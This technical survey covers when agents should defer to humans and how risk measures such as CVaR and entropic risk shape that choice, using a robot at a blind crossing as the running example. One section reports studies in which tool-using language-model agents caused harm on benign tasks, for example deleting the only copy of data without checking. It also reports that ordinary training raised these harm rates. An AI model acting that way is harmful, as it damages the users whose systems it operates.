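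In *Pessimism about unknown unknowns inspires conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that considers a set of plausible world-models and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of them. A single parameter controls the size of the set, and a larger set makes the agent more pessimistic. Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent can defer to a mentor at any step. The agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, while its probability of deferring goes to zero.

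A sufficiently pessimistic agent also avoids causing any event of a specified complexity that has never happened before, with a probability as high as the designer likes. This protects against new kinds of disaster without anyone having to define "bad". Cohen and Hutter note that the agent is computationally tractable only with very simple classes of models.

This agent is pessimistic about which model is true, but not about chance within a model. Suppose its set contains one model with a crash rate of 1 per cent and another with a rate of 5 per cent. Under the second, crossing has an expected return of −15.5, so the agent prefers the detour, which returns 2. Once the data rule out the second model, the worst expected return for crossing among the remaining models is 4.9, and the agent crosses. The guarantee about new events doesn't prevent crossing indefinitely either, because a crash is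 no longer a new event once one has happened.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) lets the agent pass some actions to an adviser. The algorithm adapts posterior sampling, in which the agent draws a model at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Kosoy adds a routine that decides which actions to delegate, and proves a regret bound that holds even when the environment contains traps from which the agent can't recover, but only for finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. With finitely many states, an agent can eventually ask about all of them, but Plaut and colleagues object that a real agent never sees exactly the same state twice.

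In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy's adviser only has to avoid catastrophic actions and give some positive probability to a nearly optimal one. The agent can then learn to earn more reward than its adviser. An action is catastrophic if its expected loss remains a fixed share of all future value however patient the agent is. If a crash ended the robot's deliveries for good, crossing would be catastrophic when a safe detour existed, because a 1 per cent chance of losing everything outweighs any short delay over a long enough future. An acceptable adviser would therefore never cross. If every route carried the same 1 per cent risk, however, none would be catastrophic by this definition, and delegating would not reduce the risk.

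### Copying a mentor who takes chances

Regret measures the agent's performance relative to its mentor's, so low regret doesn't mean the agent is safe. Suppose the mentor survives each round with probability 0.999, and the remaining risk is irreducible. The mentor then survives 1,000 rounds with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. An agent with zero regret does no better than the mentor, so it also has about a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over those rounds.

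The objective gives this agent no reason to ask, because a query produces the mentor's action and therefore the mentor's payoff. If the robot already knows that the mentor would cross, it gets 0.99 whether it crosses immediately or asks first. The algorithm also can't identify the dangerous rounds, because its decisions don't depend on payoffs. It asks about unfamiliar inputs and a random sample of familiar ones, and a crossing that the robot has seen a thousand times is familiar even if it is dangerous.

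The guarantee weakens over longer runs. The same mentor has only about a 0.000045 probability of surviving 10,000 rounds, so even an agent certain to cause a catastrophe has regret no greater than that. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee becomes trivial when the mentor's chance of survival goes to zero. They recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

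The 2025 paper measures regret for catastrophe as the log of the mentor's chance of survival minus the log of the agent's. An agent half as likely to survive as its mentor has a regret of about 0.69, however low the mentor's chance is. This fixes the problem with long runs, but an agent that matches a reckless mentor still has zero regret.

Learning from a mentor can still reduce a robot's exposure to irreducible risk if the mentor is cautious and a safe action exists. A robot that copies a mentor who always takes the detour will never crash at the crossing. It doesn't need to hand over control there, because it has learned to take the detour.

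### How many requests each kind produces

Requests made to learn and requests made because of risk grow at different rates. Suppose 2 per cent of an agent's steps are high-stakes and it hands over every one of them. Its requests then grow in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the total for an agent that asks only to learn might grow like the square root of that number.

| Steps so far | Risk-driven handovers | Learning-driven queries |
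|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

The learning agent asks more often at first. The two agents have made the same number of requests after 2,500 steps, but after a million the risk-driven agent has made twenty times as many. It still hands over 2 per cent of its steps, while the learning agent's rate has fallen to 0.1 per cent.

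Square-root growth is optimistic for the algorithms described above. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2025 bound allows about 32,000 queries in a million steps when one number describes the state, 100,000 with two numbers, and over 530,000 with ten. These are worst-case limits, and an agent might ask much less. If it did ask that often, its learning queries would outnumber the 20,000 risk-driven handovers, and even with one number the two totals would not be equal until about 6 million steps.

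The share of steps with a learning query goes to zero regardless of the exact rate. If a fixed share of steps is dangerous, an agent with this property must eventually stop asking at nearly all of the dangerous steps. Plaut and colleagues consider this a success because they want the agent to become self-sufficient, but it would be a failure in a system meant to put a human in charge of every dangerous step.

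Whether 20,000 handovers are worthwhile depends on what the human adds. If the operator can halt the traffic, every handover at the crossing gains the same 1.1 points, before the deduction for the call. If the robot only needs to know whether the company accepts a 1 per cent risk, one answer can cover all 20,000 cases.

### Asking only when an answer could change the decision

The value-of-advice system of Shihab and colleagues applies the learning-driven idea to each separate call. Before asking, the agent predicts the answers its adviser might give and works out what it would do after each one, including ignoring it. It asks only if

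estimated gain from asking − margin for error ≥ price of the call,

and only while it has calls left in its budget. A separate test, which the paper calls a certificate, decides whether to follow the advice. The agent takes the advised action only if the lowest plausible value of that action is close enough to the highest plausible value of any action.

Shihab and colleagues argue that rewards in a merely noisy state may vary widely, but asking cannot improve the decision if every plausible model recommends the same action. The blind crossing is such a state. The return from crossing has a standard deviation of about 51 points, but every model that includes the known odds gives crossing an expected return of 4.9.

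The argument assumes that the adviser can only choose among the agent's own actions, as in this system. If the estimated gain included an operator's power to halt the traffic, the same rule would result in a call whenever the penalty for calling was at most 1.1 points, minus any margin for error.

The two navigation tasks come from BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds in which an agent follows written instructions. The advisers were language models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and each result averages 20 runs of 60 episodes. The table shows the results with the smaller adviser on a task that requires the agent to go to an object.

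| When the agent asks | Average return | Calls per run |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 |
| At every step | 0.056 | 3,408 |
| When it is uncertain | 0.087 | 557 |
| When the predicted gain justifies the price | 0.122 | 75 |

With the larger adviser, the value rule made 82 calls and the results were almost the same. Asking when uncertain used over seven times as many calls as the value rule and did no better than never asking, which supports the claim that uncertainty alone is a poor trigger.

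The experiment gives much less support to the idea that the rule finds the right moments to ask. An agent that made the same number of calls at the start of training did about as well. The value rule clearly beat randomly timed calls only on this task, and only with the smaller adviser. On the second task, the rule still made 59 to 65 calls, although advice brought no measurable benefit. The version with a mathematical guarantee never asked, because its margin for error, about 2.14, was larger than any possible gain. Support for the claim about noisy states therefore comes from the argument, which is sound for an adviser with no extra information or options.

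### Different responses to different kinds of uncertainty

*TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate triggers on a simulated robot arm lifting a cube. The first measures how far the current sensor readings are from those recorded in normal operation. When it fires, the system averages five new readings. The second compares the arm's actual movement with the predictions of five learned models. When the error is too large, the physics has probably changed, and the system weakens the arm's action by 30 per cent.

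Kumar and colleagues trained the five models on both clean and noisy readings, so that sensor noise alone would rarely set off the second trigger. They compared the system with the original policy and with a version that applied both responses whenever either trigger fired. The table gives the percentage of successful lifts over 1,000 episodes per condition.

| Condition | Original policy | Combined trigger | Separate triggers |
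|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100.0 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| Noisy sensors | 63.8 | 80.6 | 94.2 |
| Cube twice as heavy | 72.4 | 70.1 | 84.2 |
| Noisy sensors and heavy cube | 44.6 | 59.4 | 80.4 |

With a heavy cube and accurate sensors, the combined trigger did worse than leaving the policy alone. It replaced correct readings on 17.2 per cent of steps, which introduced errors. The separate triggers mostly avoided this. When only the sensors were noisy, the first of them fired on 85.2 per cent of steps and the second on 1.8 per cent.

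This is good evidence for matching the response to the source of the uncertainty, but it isn't evidence about irreducible risk. Kumar and colleagues call the sensor noise aleatoric, but it is reducible under the definition used here, because averaging five readings cuts its variance to a fifth. The simulation also makes reducing the noise unusually easy, because the system can draw new readings from exactly the same physical state. No human takes over in either case. At the blind crossing, a robot with accurate sensors and familiar physics would set off neither trigger, so it would cross.

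### How to tell which kind of deferral a system has

A system may defer because a situation is new even though its designers say it defers because the situation is dangerous. Novelty and danger often coincide early in training. The simplest test is to send the robot to the same crossing thousands of times, with the same odds, and track how often it makes requests. Requests made in order to learn should become rarer, while those made because of risk should continue at the same rate.

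The route has to stay the same during this test, because an agent that keeps meeting new situations will keep asking about them. Persistent requests are also weak evidence by themselves, as the useless calls on the second BabyAI task show. Fading requests can mislead too, because a robot that asks about its principal's risk tolerance will stop once it knows the answer, even though its questions were about risk.

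A better test varies danger and familiarity separately. At a crossing the robot knows well, the tester could reduce the harm of a crash from 500 points to 5, which raises the expected return of crossing to 9.85. A risk-driven system should then stop deferring. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues would behave as before, since it never uses payoffs. The tester could then send the robot down an unfamiliar path with no traffic.

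| Situation | Learning-driven system | Risk-driven system |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and harmless | Rarely asks | Keeps control |
| Familiar and dangerous | Rarely asks | Hands over |
| New and harmless | Asks | Keeps control |
| New and dangerous | Asks | Hands over |

The two systems behave differently only in the two middle rows. In a new and dangerous situation, the natural choice for a safety demonstration, both ask. A test should also vary the harm only where the robot has nothing left to learn. In an unfamiliar place, a system like that of Shihab and colleagues may ask more when the stakes rise, because a correct answer is then worth more.

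Raising the penalty for each call is less informative. On the object task, Shihab and colleagues' agent made 4.16 calls per episode with no penalty, 0.56 with a penalty of 0.01 and none with a penalty of 0.05. But a robot that calls because of risk and takes the penalty into account would also stop calling an operator who can halt traffic once the penalty passed 1.1 points.

The tester can also give the robot the mentor's answer before it decides. A robot that asks only to learn what the mentor would do then has no reason to ask. One that defers because of risk would still hand over to the mentor at the crossing, because knowing that the mentor would cross doesn't make the traffic less dangerous.

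## Measures of tail risk

A robot that defers on a familiar crossing because it is dangerous needs a measure of that danger. Expected return can't provide one, because it doesn't distinguish a 1 per cent chance of losing 500 points from a certain loss of 5 points. The crossing has an expected return of 4.9, so an agent that maximises expected return would have no preference between crossing and a sure return of 4.9, and it would turn down a sure 4.8.

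A risk measure turns the whole distribution of returns into one number. Expected return and the worst possible return are both risk measures, and most of the useful ones lie between them. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, use a self-driving car to show the problem with each extreme. Passengers would not be reassured to hear that the car does not crash on average, but a car that planned only for the worst case would never leave the garage.

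Engineers sometimes keep expected return as the objective and raise the penalty for a crash. At the crossing, any penalty above 790 points makes a risk-neutral robot take the detour. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, objects that this makes rewards harder to design and can obscure what the algorithm is optimising. If the company thinks a crash does 500 points of harm, a penalty of 800 mixes its estimate of the harm with its aversion to risk.

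### Variance, value at risk and limits on crash probability

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For the crossing it is 0.99 × 5.1² + 0.01 × 504.9², or about 2,575. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 51 points. The detour has a variance of zero. A robot can take variance into account by maximising the mean minus k times the variance, where a larger k makes it more cautious.

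This rule penalises good surprises as well as bad ones. If k is 1 and the company adds a bonus of 10 points for every safe crossing, no outcome gets worse, but the score for crossing falls from about −2,570 to −2,662 because the bonus widens the gap between a safe crossing and a crash. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example, in which the rule rejects a controller that does at least as well as its rival under every disturbance.

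Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the return at the edge of the worst share α of outcomes. Suppose 100 equally likely crossings are ordered from worst to best, where the first is a crash that returns −500 and the other 99 return +10. The fifth is a safe crossing, so VaR at the 5% level is +10, which is better than the detour's 2. It would still be +10 if a crash returned −5 million. At the 1% level, VaR is −500 because the first crossing is the crash.

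A company can also limit the probability of a crash directly, which has the advantage that nobody has to put a number on the harm. The crossing is acceptable under a limit of 5 per cent but not under one of 0.5 per cent. Majumdar and Pavone consider such limits suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as collisions, but not for outcomes that vary in severity. A limit on collisions counts a scratched bumper the same as a death unless the company sets a separate limit for each.

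### The average of the worst outcomes

CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst share α of outcomes. At the 5% level, the worst twentieth of crossings consists of one part crashes and four parts safe crossings, so

CVaR = (0.01 × (−500) + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −92.

At the 10% level the same calculation gives −41, and at the 1% level only crashes remain, so CVaR is −500. For any α of at least 1%, the CVaR of crossing is 10 − 5.1/α. This equals the detour's return of 2 when α is about 0.64, so a robot that maximises CVaR takes the detour at levels below about 64% and crosses at higher levels. At 100%, CVaR is the expected return, 4.9.

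A common shorthand defines CVaR as the average of all returns at or below VaR. At the crossing, every return is at or below +10, so the shorthand gives 4.9, the average of all returns, which hides the risk. The exact definition includes only enough safe crossings to fill the worst twentieth of returns. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, the abstract of a talk, calls this splitting the atom of probability at VaR. In an example from *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions* (Oliveira, 2026), the shorthand gives an average tail return of −20, but the correct figure is −30.

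Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to calculate CVaR without first finding VaR. In terms of the return X, their formula is

CVaR = maximum over w of { w − E[max(w − X, 0)] / α }.

The number w is a trial value for VaR. The formula takes w and subtracts the average shortfall below it, multiplied by 1/α. At the 5% level, w = 0 gives 0 − 20 × 0.01 × 500 = −100, and w = 20 gives −282. The maximum is at w = 10, which gives 10 − 20 × 0.01 × 510 = −92. The maximising w is VaR and the maximum is CVaR. An algorithm can adjust w and the agent's decisions together, which makes CVaR much easier to optimise than VaR. The 1999 paper assumes that returns vary continuously, but *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to discrete outcomes like those at the crossing.

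CVaR ignores whatever happens outside the tail. At the 1% level, crossing would still rate −500 if a safe crossing returned +10,000.

### Entropic risk

Entropic risk includes every outcome but gives much more weight to the bad ones. In the form that *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses for returns,

entropic risk = −(1/β) × ln E[exp(−βX)],

where a larger β means more caution. At β = 0.01, the exponential is about 0.9 for a safe crossing and 148 for a crash. Their average is 0.99 × 0.905 + 0.01 × 148.4 = 2.38, so the entropic risk of crossing is −100 × ln 2.38, or about −87. At β = 0.001 it is about +3.4, and the robot crosses. The crossing and the detour tie when β is about 0.0017.

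These figures are certainty equivalents. A principal's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the guaranteed return they consider as good as the gamble, and entropic risk gives this value for anyone with an exponential utility function. A principal with β = 0.01 would accept a certain loss of up to 87 points to stop the robot from crossing.

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) traces this approach to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson and calls entropic risk the most widely used measure for risk-sensitive decisions over time. One reason, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), is that entropic risk keeps decisions at different times consistent.

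For small risks, entropic risk is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. At β = 0.001, this approximation gives 3.6 for the crossing, close to the exact value of 3.4. At β = 0.01, it gives −8 when the exact value is −87, so it is badly wrong for a rare, large loss.

| Measure | Rating of crossing | Choice against a sure 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 4.9 | Cross |
| VaR at 5% | +10 | Cross |
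| VaR at 1% | −500 | Detour |
| CVaR at 80% | 3.6 | Cross |
| CVaR at 10% | −41 | Detour |
| CVaR at 5% | −92 | Detour |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.001 | 3.4 | Cross |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | −87 | Detour |

### Conditions for a sensible measure

Financial mathematicians call a risk measure coherent if it meets four conditions, which Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, trace to work by Artzner and others. In terms of returns, they are:

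- If one action returns at least as much as another whatever happens, it rates at least as high.
- Adding a sure amount to every return raises the rating by that amount.
- Doubling every return doubles the rating, and the same goes for any other positive multiple.
- Two risky activities together rate at least as high as the sum of their separate ratings, because one may go well when the other goes badly.

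CVaR meets all four. The bonus for safe crossings showed that the mean-variance rule breaks the first condition.

VaR violates the last property. If two robots use separate crossings and the company applies VaR at the 1.5% level, VaR rates each robot alone at +10, because its chance of a crash is below 1.5%. The chance that at least one crashes is 1.99%, so VaR rates the pair at −490, which is worse than the sum of +20. CVaR at the same level rates each robot at −330 and the pair at about −493, which is better than the sum of −660.

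Entropic risk breaks the third condition. If an engineer records returns in tenths of a point but leaves β at 0.001, the rating of crossing changes from +3.4 points to about −867 tenths, and the robot takes the detour only because the units changed. To prevent this, the engineer has to remember to divide β by ten.

Majumdar and Pavone explain these conditions with an imaginary agency that demands a deposit before a robot may operate. They add two more conditions and recommend that robots use only measures that meet all six. Every such measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. For example, a principal could weight the 100% and 5% levels equally, which gives the crossing a value of −43.55. Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge that the conditions about combining risks may not suit low-level control, where a robot can't perform the parts of a task separately. They also note that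 the Basel Committee replaced VaR with CVaR for banks' market risk in 2014.

### Aversion to risk and distrust of the odds

CVaR's second definition, called its dual form, is the lowest expected return that an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of outcomes. The adversary may multiply each probability by at most 1/α, and the probabilities must still add up to 1 (*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, 2021).

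At the 5% level the largest multiplier is 20. The adversary raises the chance of a crash from 1 to 20 per cent and lowers that of a safe crossing to 80 per cent. The expected return is then 0.2 × (−500) + 0.8 × 10 = −92, the same as the average over the worst twentieth. At the 64% level, where crossing and the detour tie, the multiplier is about 1.57. This raises the crash rate to about 1.57 per cent, the rate at which a risk-neutral robot would have no preference between crossing and the detour.

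Entropic risk has a similar dual form. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) describes it as a worst-case average in which the adversary can change the original probabilities without a fixed limit but is penalised for doing so. At β = 0.01, the adversary does best by raising the chance of a crash to about 62 per cent. The expected return falls to about −308, and adding the penalty of 221 gives −87.

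A robot may take the detour because it is averse to a 1 per cent risk or because it treats a higher risk as plausible, and its behaviour at the crossing doesn't show which. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent rates the crossing at −15.5 as long as it still treats a 5 per cent crash rate as plausible. An agent that is certain of the 1 per cent figure but uses CVaR at the 20 per cent level gives the same rating.

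Once more traffic records rule out the 5 per cent model, the pessimistic agent crosses, while the CVaR agent keeps taking the detour. After ten thousand recorded crossings with about a hundred crashes, nobody could seriously believe in a crash rate of 20 per cent, but a principal could still reasonably use CVaR at the 5 per cent level. The multiplier of 20 then reflects how much the principal dislikes bad outcomes, not doubt about the records.

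The distinction affects what help the robot needs. If it distrusts its odds, someone with better records can let it cross, but if it trusts them and is averse to the risk, it needs a safer option. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, present the equivalence as a reason to use CVaR, since one objective then protects against both chance and errors in the model. That is useful in a finished controller, but it makes its caution harder to interpret. Their proof covers whole runs, with an adversary whose total changes across the steps are limited.

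### Choosing an action and deciding to hand over

An agent can use a risk measure to choose its own actions or to decide when to give up control. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) use one to choose actions, and no human or fallback policy takes over. They trained a simulated robot to reach a target while avoiding obstacles and restricted areas, and added a penalty based on the CVaR of its safety violations. The robot reached its target more often and collided less than risk-neutral versions.

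At the crossing, a robot that maximises CVaR at the 5% level takes the detour and never needs to defer. A risk-neutral robot could use the same measure to decide when to defer. It would propose to cross, calculate a CVaR of −92 and hand control to the fallback policy because this is below a threshold such as −50. If the fallback policy always takes the detour, both robots take the same route.

Adding the alarm to the risk-averse robot would usually change nothing. That robot proposes the detour, which rates 2, so the alarm stays silent. It would go off only if every available action were bad, for instance if roadworks had closed the detour.

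An operator who can halt the traffic offers a sure return of 6, which is 4 points more than the detour, but an alarm that checks only the proposed action would never prompt the robot to call. To get those 4 points, the robot has to rate calling the operator alongside its other options. It should then call whenever the penalty for calling is less than 4 points. For the risk-neutral robot, the limit was 1.1 points because its alternative was worth 4.9.

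### Training tool-using agents on entropic risk

Tail-Aware Post-training (*TAP*), a method from November 2026, applies entropic risk to language-model agents that use software tools. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the harm such agents do on ordinary requests is rare but severe. For example, deleting files without checking them usually works, while checking takes a little extra work every time.

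In the worked example, acting immediately loses 1.5 points one time in ten, and checking first always loses 0.3. The average loss from acting immediately is only 0.15, so an agent trained on average reward doesn't check. But with β = 2, the risk is as bad as a certain loss of about 0.53, so a user with that attitude to risk would rather check first.

Tail-Aware Post-training modifies GRPO, a standard training algorithm. For each request, GRPO samples a group of attempts (32 in these experiments), scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Tail-Aware Post-training calculates the same score, z, then weights each attempt in proportion to exp(−2z), so the worst attempts dominate the update. Dong and colleagues used the factor of 2 for every model without tuning it.

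They also built SafeTask, a set of 1,295 harmless requests in simulated business systems. On average, 12.4 per cent of episodes contain a hidden hazard. One request is to delete three old pricing tables. In the dangerous version, the tables hold the only copy of 1,126 prices, and the agent can find this out with a checking tool. The table below shows how often agents caused harm in test episodes with a hazard.

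| Model | Before training | GRPO | Tail-Aware Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 56.9% |

Ordinary training made every model more dangerous, while tail-aware training left them all safer than they started. The tail-aware agents still completed 94 to 99 per cent of tasks when no hazard was present, so they had not become safer by refusing to work. But even the best of them caused harm in more than half of the dangerous episodes.

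Qwen3-8B did much better on CAPE-Bench, where a hidden fact determines whether the agent has authority to act. Its rate of violations in dangerous episodes fell from 31.2 per cent to zero, whereas after GRPO it was 86.3 per cent. The model achieved this by asking for permission in almost every episode. The extra call had little downside in the benchmark, but asking that often could overwhelm human operators. The other two models still committed violations in over a quarter of dangerous episodes.

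These experiments show that the training objective matters when the risky action has the better average. They don't measure how often real tasks have this structure, because Dong and colleagues kept a SafeTask task only if acting immediately earned more on average than the best safe method and did clearly worse over the worst quarter of outcomes.

Dong and colleagues also conclude that increasing the penalty for harm cannot replace changing the objective. When they multiplied all negative rewards by eight, Qwen3-8B still caused harm in 94.3 per cent of dangerous SafeTask episodes. This is good evidence about GRPO, but not about expected return in general. Because GRPO standardises rewards, a single harmful attempt in a group of 32 gets a standardised score of about −5.6 at worst, however large the penalty. An agent that compared raw averages would respond to the penalty, as the robot does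 at 790 points.

Standardising also weakens the claim that β represents the user's aversion to risk. If every return at the crossing were a hundred times smaller, the standardised scores would stay the same, and so would the agent's caution. But a principal with a fixed β of 0.01 would become nearly indifferent to the risk and let the robot cross.

Most of the hazards in these benchmarks are reducible, because a check reveals them. Dong and colleagues did include irreducible risk in one smaller experiment, in which a simple agent chose between US shares, short-term government debt and cash, with outcomes drawn from real annual returns between 1927 and 2025. With the tail-aware method, the agent chose government debt with probability 0.998. Its average return was 3.3 per cent a year, compared with 12.2 per cent for the agent trained with GRPO, which almost always chose shares.

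### The measure as a value judgement

The choice of risk measure, and of α or β, determines how much return to give up for protection against bad outcomes. The odds alone can't settle that, which is the main objection to treating a risk measure as a technical setting. Someone who needs the money next year might be happy with the agent that chose government debt, but someone saving for a retirement forty years away probably would not, although both face the same distribution of annual returns.

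The coherence conditions don't determine which risk measure to use, because both expected return and the worst possible return meet them. Tamar and colleagues say the best measure depends on the problem, including how sensitive the decision-maker is to rare events and how easily the agent can estimate the measure from data. Rigter gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that is best for most patients but seriously harms a few. A doctor could choose the safer treatment for everyone, but Rigter suggests it might be better to let each patient decide.

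The objection is correct, but it applies equally to expected return. A company that tells its robot to maximise the average has decided that a 1 per cent chance of losing 500 points is no worse than a certain loss of 5. CVaR at least expresses the attitude to risk as a separate number, which the principal can inspect and change without altering the estimate of harm.

How much the exact CVaR level matters depends on how the robot uses CVaR. If the robot uses it to choose a route, 5% and 10% give the same result, since every level below about 64% leads to the detour. If the robot hands over control whenever CVaR falls below −50, it hands over at the 5% level, where crossing has a CVaR of −92, but keeps control at the 10% level, where the CVaR is −41.

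## Risk over a long run of decisions

A robot that rates each crossing separately can miss the danger of making many crossings. Suppose the company allows any crossing with a crash risk of 1 per cent or less, and the robot meets 100 blind crossings in a day, each with a 1 per cent risk. The rule allows every crossing, but the chance of at least one crash that day is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

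A stricter limit on each step can bound the total risk, but only crudely. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) shows that to guarantee a probability S of completing N steps safely, a uniform limit must make each step safe with probability at least (N − 1 + S)/N. For 95 per cent safety over 100 crossings, that is 99.95 per cent. If each crossing carries a 1 per cent risk, the robot could never cross, even though crossing once in the whole day would stay within the 5 per cent total risk allowed. Such limits also don't account for links between failures. If fog makes ten crossings dangerous at once, adding up the ten risks overstates the chance of at least one crash.

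### One measure for the run, or one at every step

A static risk measure treats the return of the whole run as a single gamble. A nested risk measure applies the same formula at every step, working backwards from the end and using each step's rating to calculate the one before. In *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, Coache and Jaimungal (2022) divide the research on risk in sequential decisions into the same two groups.

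For 100 crossings, the return is 1,000 minus 510 for each crash.

| Crashes | Return | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 36.6% |
| 1 | 490 | 37.0% |
| 2 | −20 | 18.5% |
| 3 | −530 | 6.1% |
| 4 or more | −1,040 or worse | 1.8% |

The worst 5% of runs consist of all those with four or more crashes and about half of those with three. These runs average 3.45 crashes, so the static CVaR at the 5% level is 1,000 − 510 × 3.45, or about −760.

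The nested calculation starts at the last crossing, whose CVaR is −92. At the crossing before it, the robot faces either 10 − 92 or −500 − 92, and the CVaR of that gamble is −184. Each earlier crossing subtracts another 92, so the nested CVaR of the full run is −9,200.

| Plan | Expected return | Static CVaR at 5% | Nested CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 crossings | 490 | −760 | −9,200 |
| 100 detours | 200 | 200 | 200 |

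Both static and nested CVaR favour the detours here, but their ratings of crossing differ widely. The nested rating corresponds to a run with 20 crashes, and the chance of 20 or more is about 1 in 40 billion billion. For runs of up to five crossings the two ratings are the same, because every run with a crash falls within the worst 5% of runs. Five crossings rate −460 under both. With six or more crossings, some runs with a crash fall outside the worst 5%, and static CVaR leaves them out.

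### Plans that change halfway

Suppose traffic lights at the wall work on 95 per cent of trips, and the robot then crosses safely for +10. On the other 5 per cent, the lights are out and the crossing is blind. These are the worst 5 per cent of trips, so the static CVaR calculated at the depot covers only them. It is 4.9 if the robot plans to cross on those trips and 2 if it plans to detour, so the robot sets out intending to cross even if the lights are out.

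When the robot arrives and finds the lights out, it recalculates the CVaR of crossing as −92, which is worse than the detour's 2. An alarm set at −50 would make the robot hand over a decision it had planned to make itself. If the fallback policy then takes the detour, the alarm has lowered the trip's CVaR, measured from the depot, from 4.9 to 2.

This is called time inconsistency. *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives the condition that static CVaR violates. If two plans have the same results up to some later time, and the first will rate at least as high as the second at that time whatever has happened by then, the first should also rate at least as high now.

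One remedy is to keep to the original plan by changing the level α as events unfold. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, call this precommitted CVaR. At the wall, the robot would raise α from 5% to 100%, because the worst 5% of trips are exactly those without lights, and at 100% it crosses. A company that cares only about its totals could accept this, but it is harder to justify to the driver of the hidden car, who faces a 1% chance of a crash however rarely the lights fail.

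Gagne and Dayan compare three kinds of agent on a grid. Leaving on the right earns 3 points, leaving on the left loses 2 and falling off the bottom loses 15. Any move can push the agent downwards, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so. With CVaR at the 18% level, the precommitted agent heads right from every square, even those along the bottom edge. An agent that recalculates CVaR at the same level on every move starts to the right but turns back after slipping, while the nested agent heads left from the start. A simple alarm that keeps recalculating CVaR for the rest of the run behaves like the agent that turns back.

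### Why static CVaR needs a memory

The CVaR formula compares the final return with a trial value w and penalises any shortfall. The robot's earnings so far therefore affect whether another crossing is worth the risk. With w at 500 and one crossing left, robots that have earned different amounts should act differently at the same wall.

| Return so far | Expected shortfall after the detour | Expected shortfall after crossing | Better choice |
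|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 498 | 0 | 5.02 | Detour |
| −600 | 1,098 | 1,095.1 | Cross |

The robot at −600 will miss the target whatever it does, so it maximises its expected return. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023) describes the same behaviour, in which an agent starts ignoring risk once enough has gone wrong. This is a serious defect in a handover rule, because a robot that had already crashed several times could stop handing over control when its supervisor most wanted it.

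A policy that depends only on the current state can't make these distinctions. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives a four-step example in which a policy that uses what happened earlier reaches a CVaR of 0.75, while every policy without memory gets 0.5.

The standard remedy, which Bäuerle and Ott proposed in 2011, adds one number, z, to the state. Without discounting, z starts at −w and increases by each reward, so it measures how far the robot is above or below its target. The robot needs only its position and z to choose its next action.

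*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with the original version. The first is that the agent receives its only reward at the end of the run, so a robot with 100 crossings would learn nothing about any of them until the last. The second is in the Bellman operator, the update that recalculates each state's value from the next reward and the values of possible next states. The only bounded value function the original operator settles on is zero everywhere, which gives the agent no guidance.

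Their solution is to pay the agent at every step:

step reward = shortfall before the step − shortfall after it.

For the robot at −600, the reward is 10 for a safe crossing and −500 for a crash. For the robot at 1,100, both rewards are zero. Over a run, these rewards add up to the total reduction in the shortfall, so the best policy stays the same.

With this change, the operator is a contraction. If two sets of value estimates differ by at most d, after one update they differ by at most γd, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single answer from any bounded starting point. One computation covers every α, because α affects only the choice of starting z.

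The drawback is the size of the state space. Muni and colleagues round z to a grid and prove bounds on the resulting error. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between −500 and 500, z can range from −50,000 to 50,000. A grid with steps of 10 would need 10,001 copies of every physical state.

Some researchers tried to avoid this by tracking the changing level α instead of past reward. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows that the values calculated this way can overstate the CVaR that the policy achieves, so an alarm based on them could fail to go off when the policy is too risky.

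### Consistent measures and their caution

Nested measures avoid time inconsistency because the rating at each step includes the ratings the robot will use later. In the traffic-light example, the rating a robot computes at the depot with a nested measure accounts for the detour it will take if the lights are out. Chow and Pavone cite a proof that, under weak assumptions, every time-consistent risk measure has this nested form.

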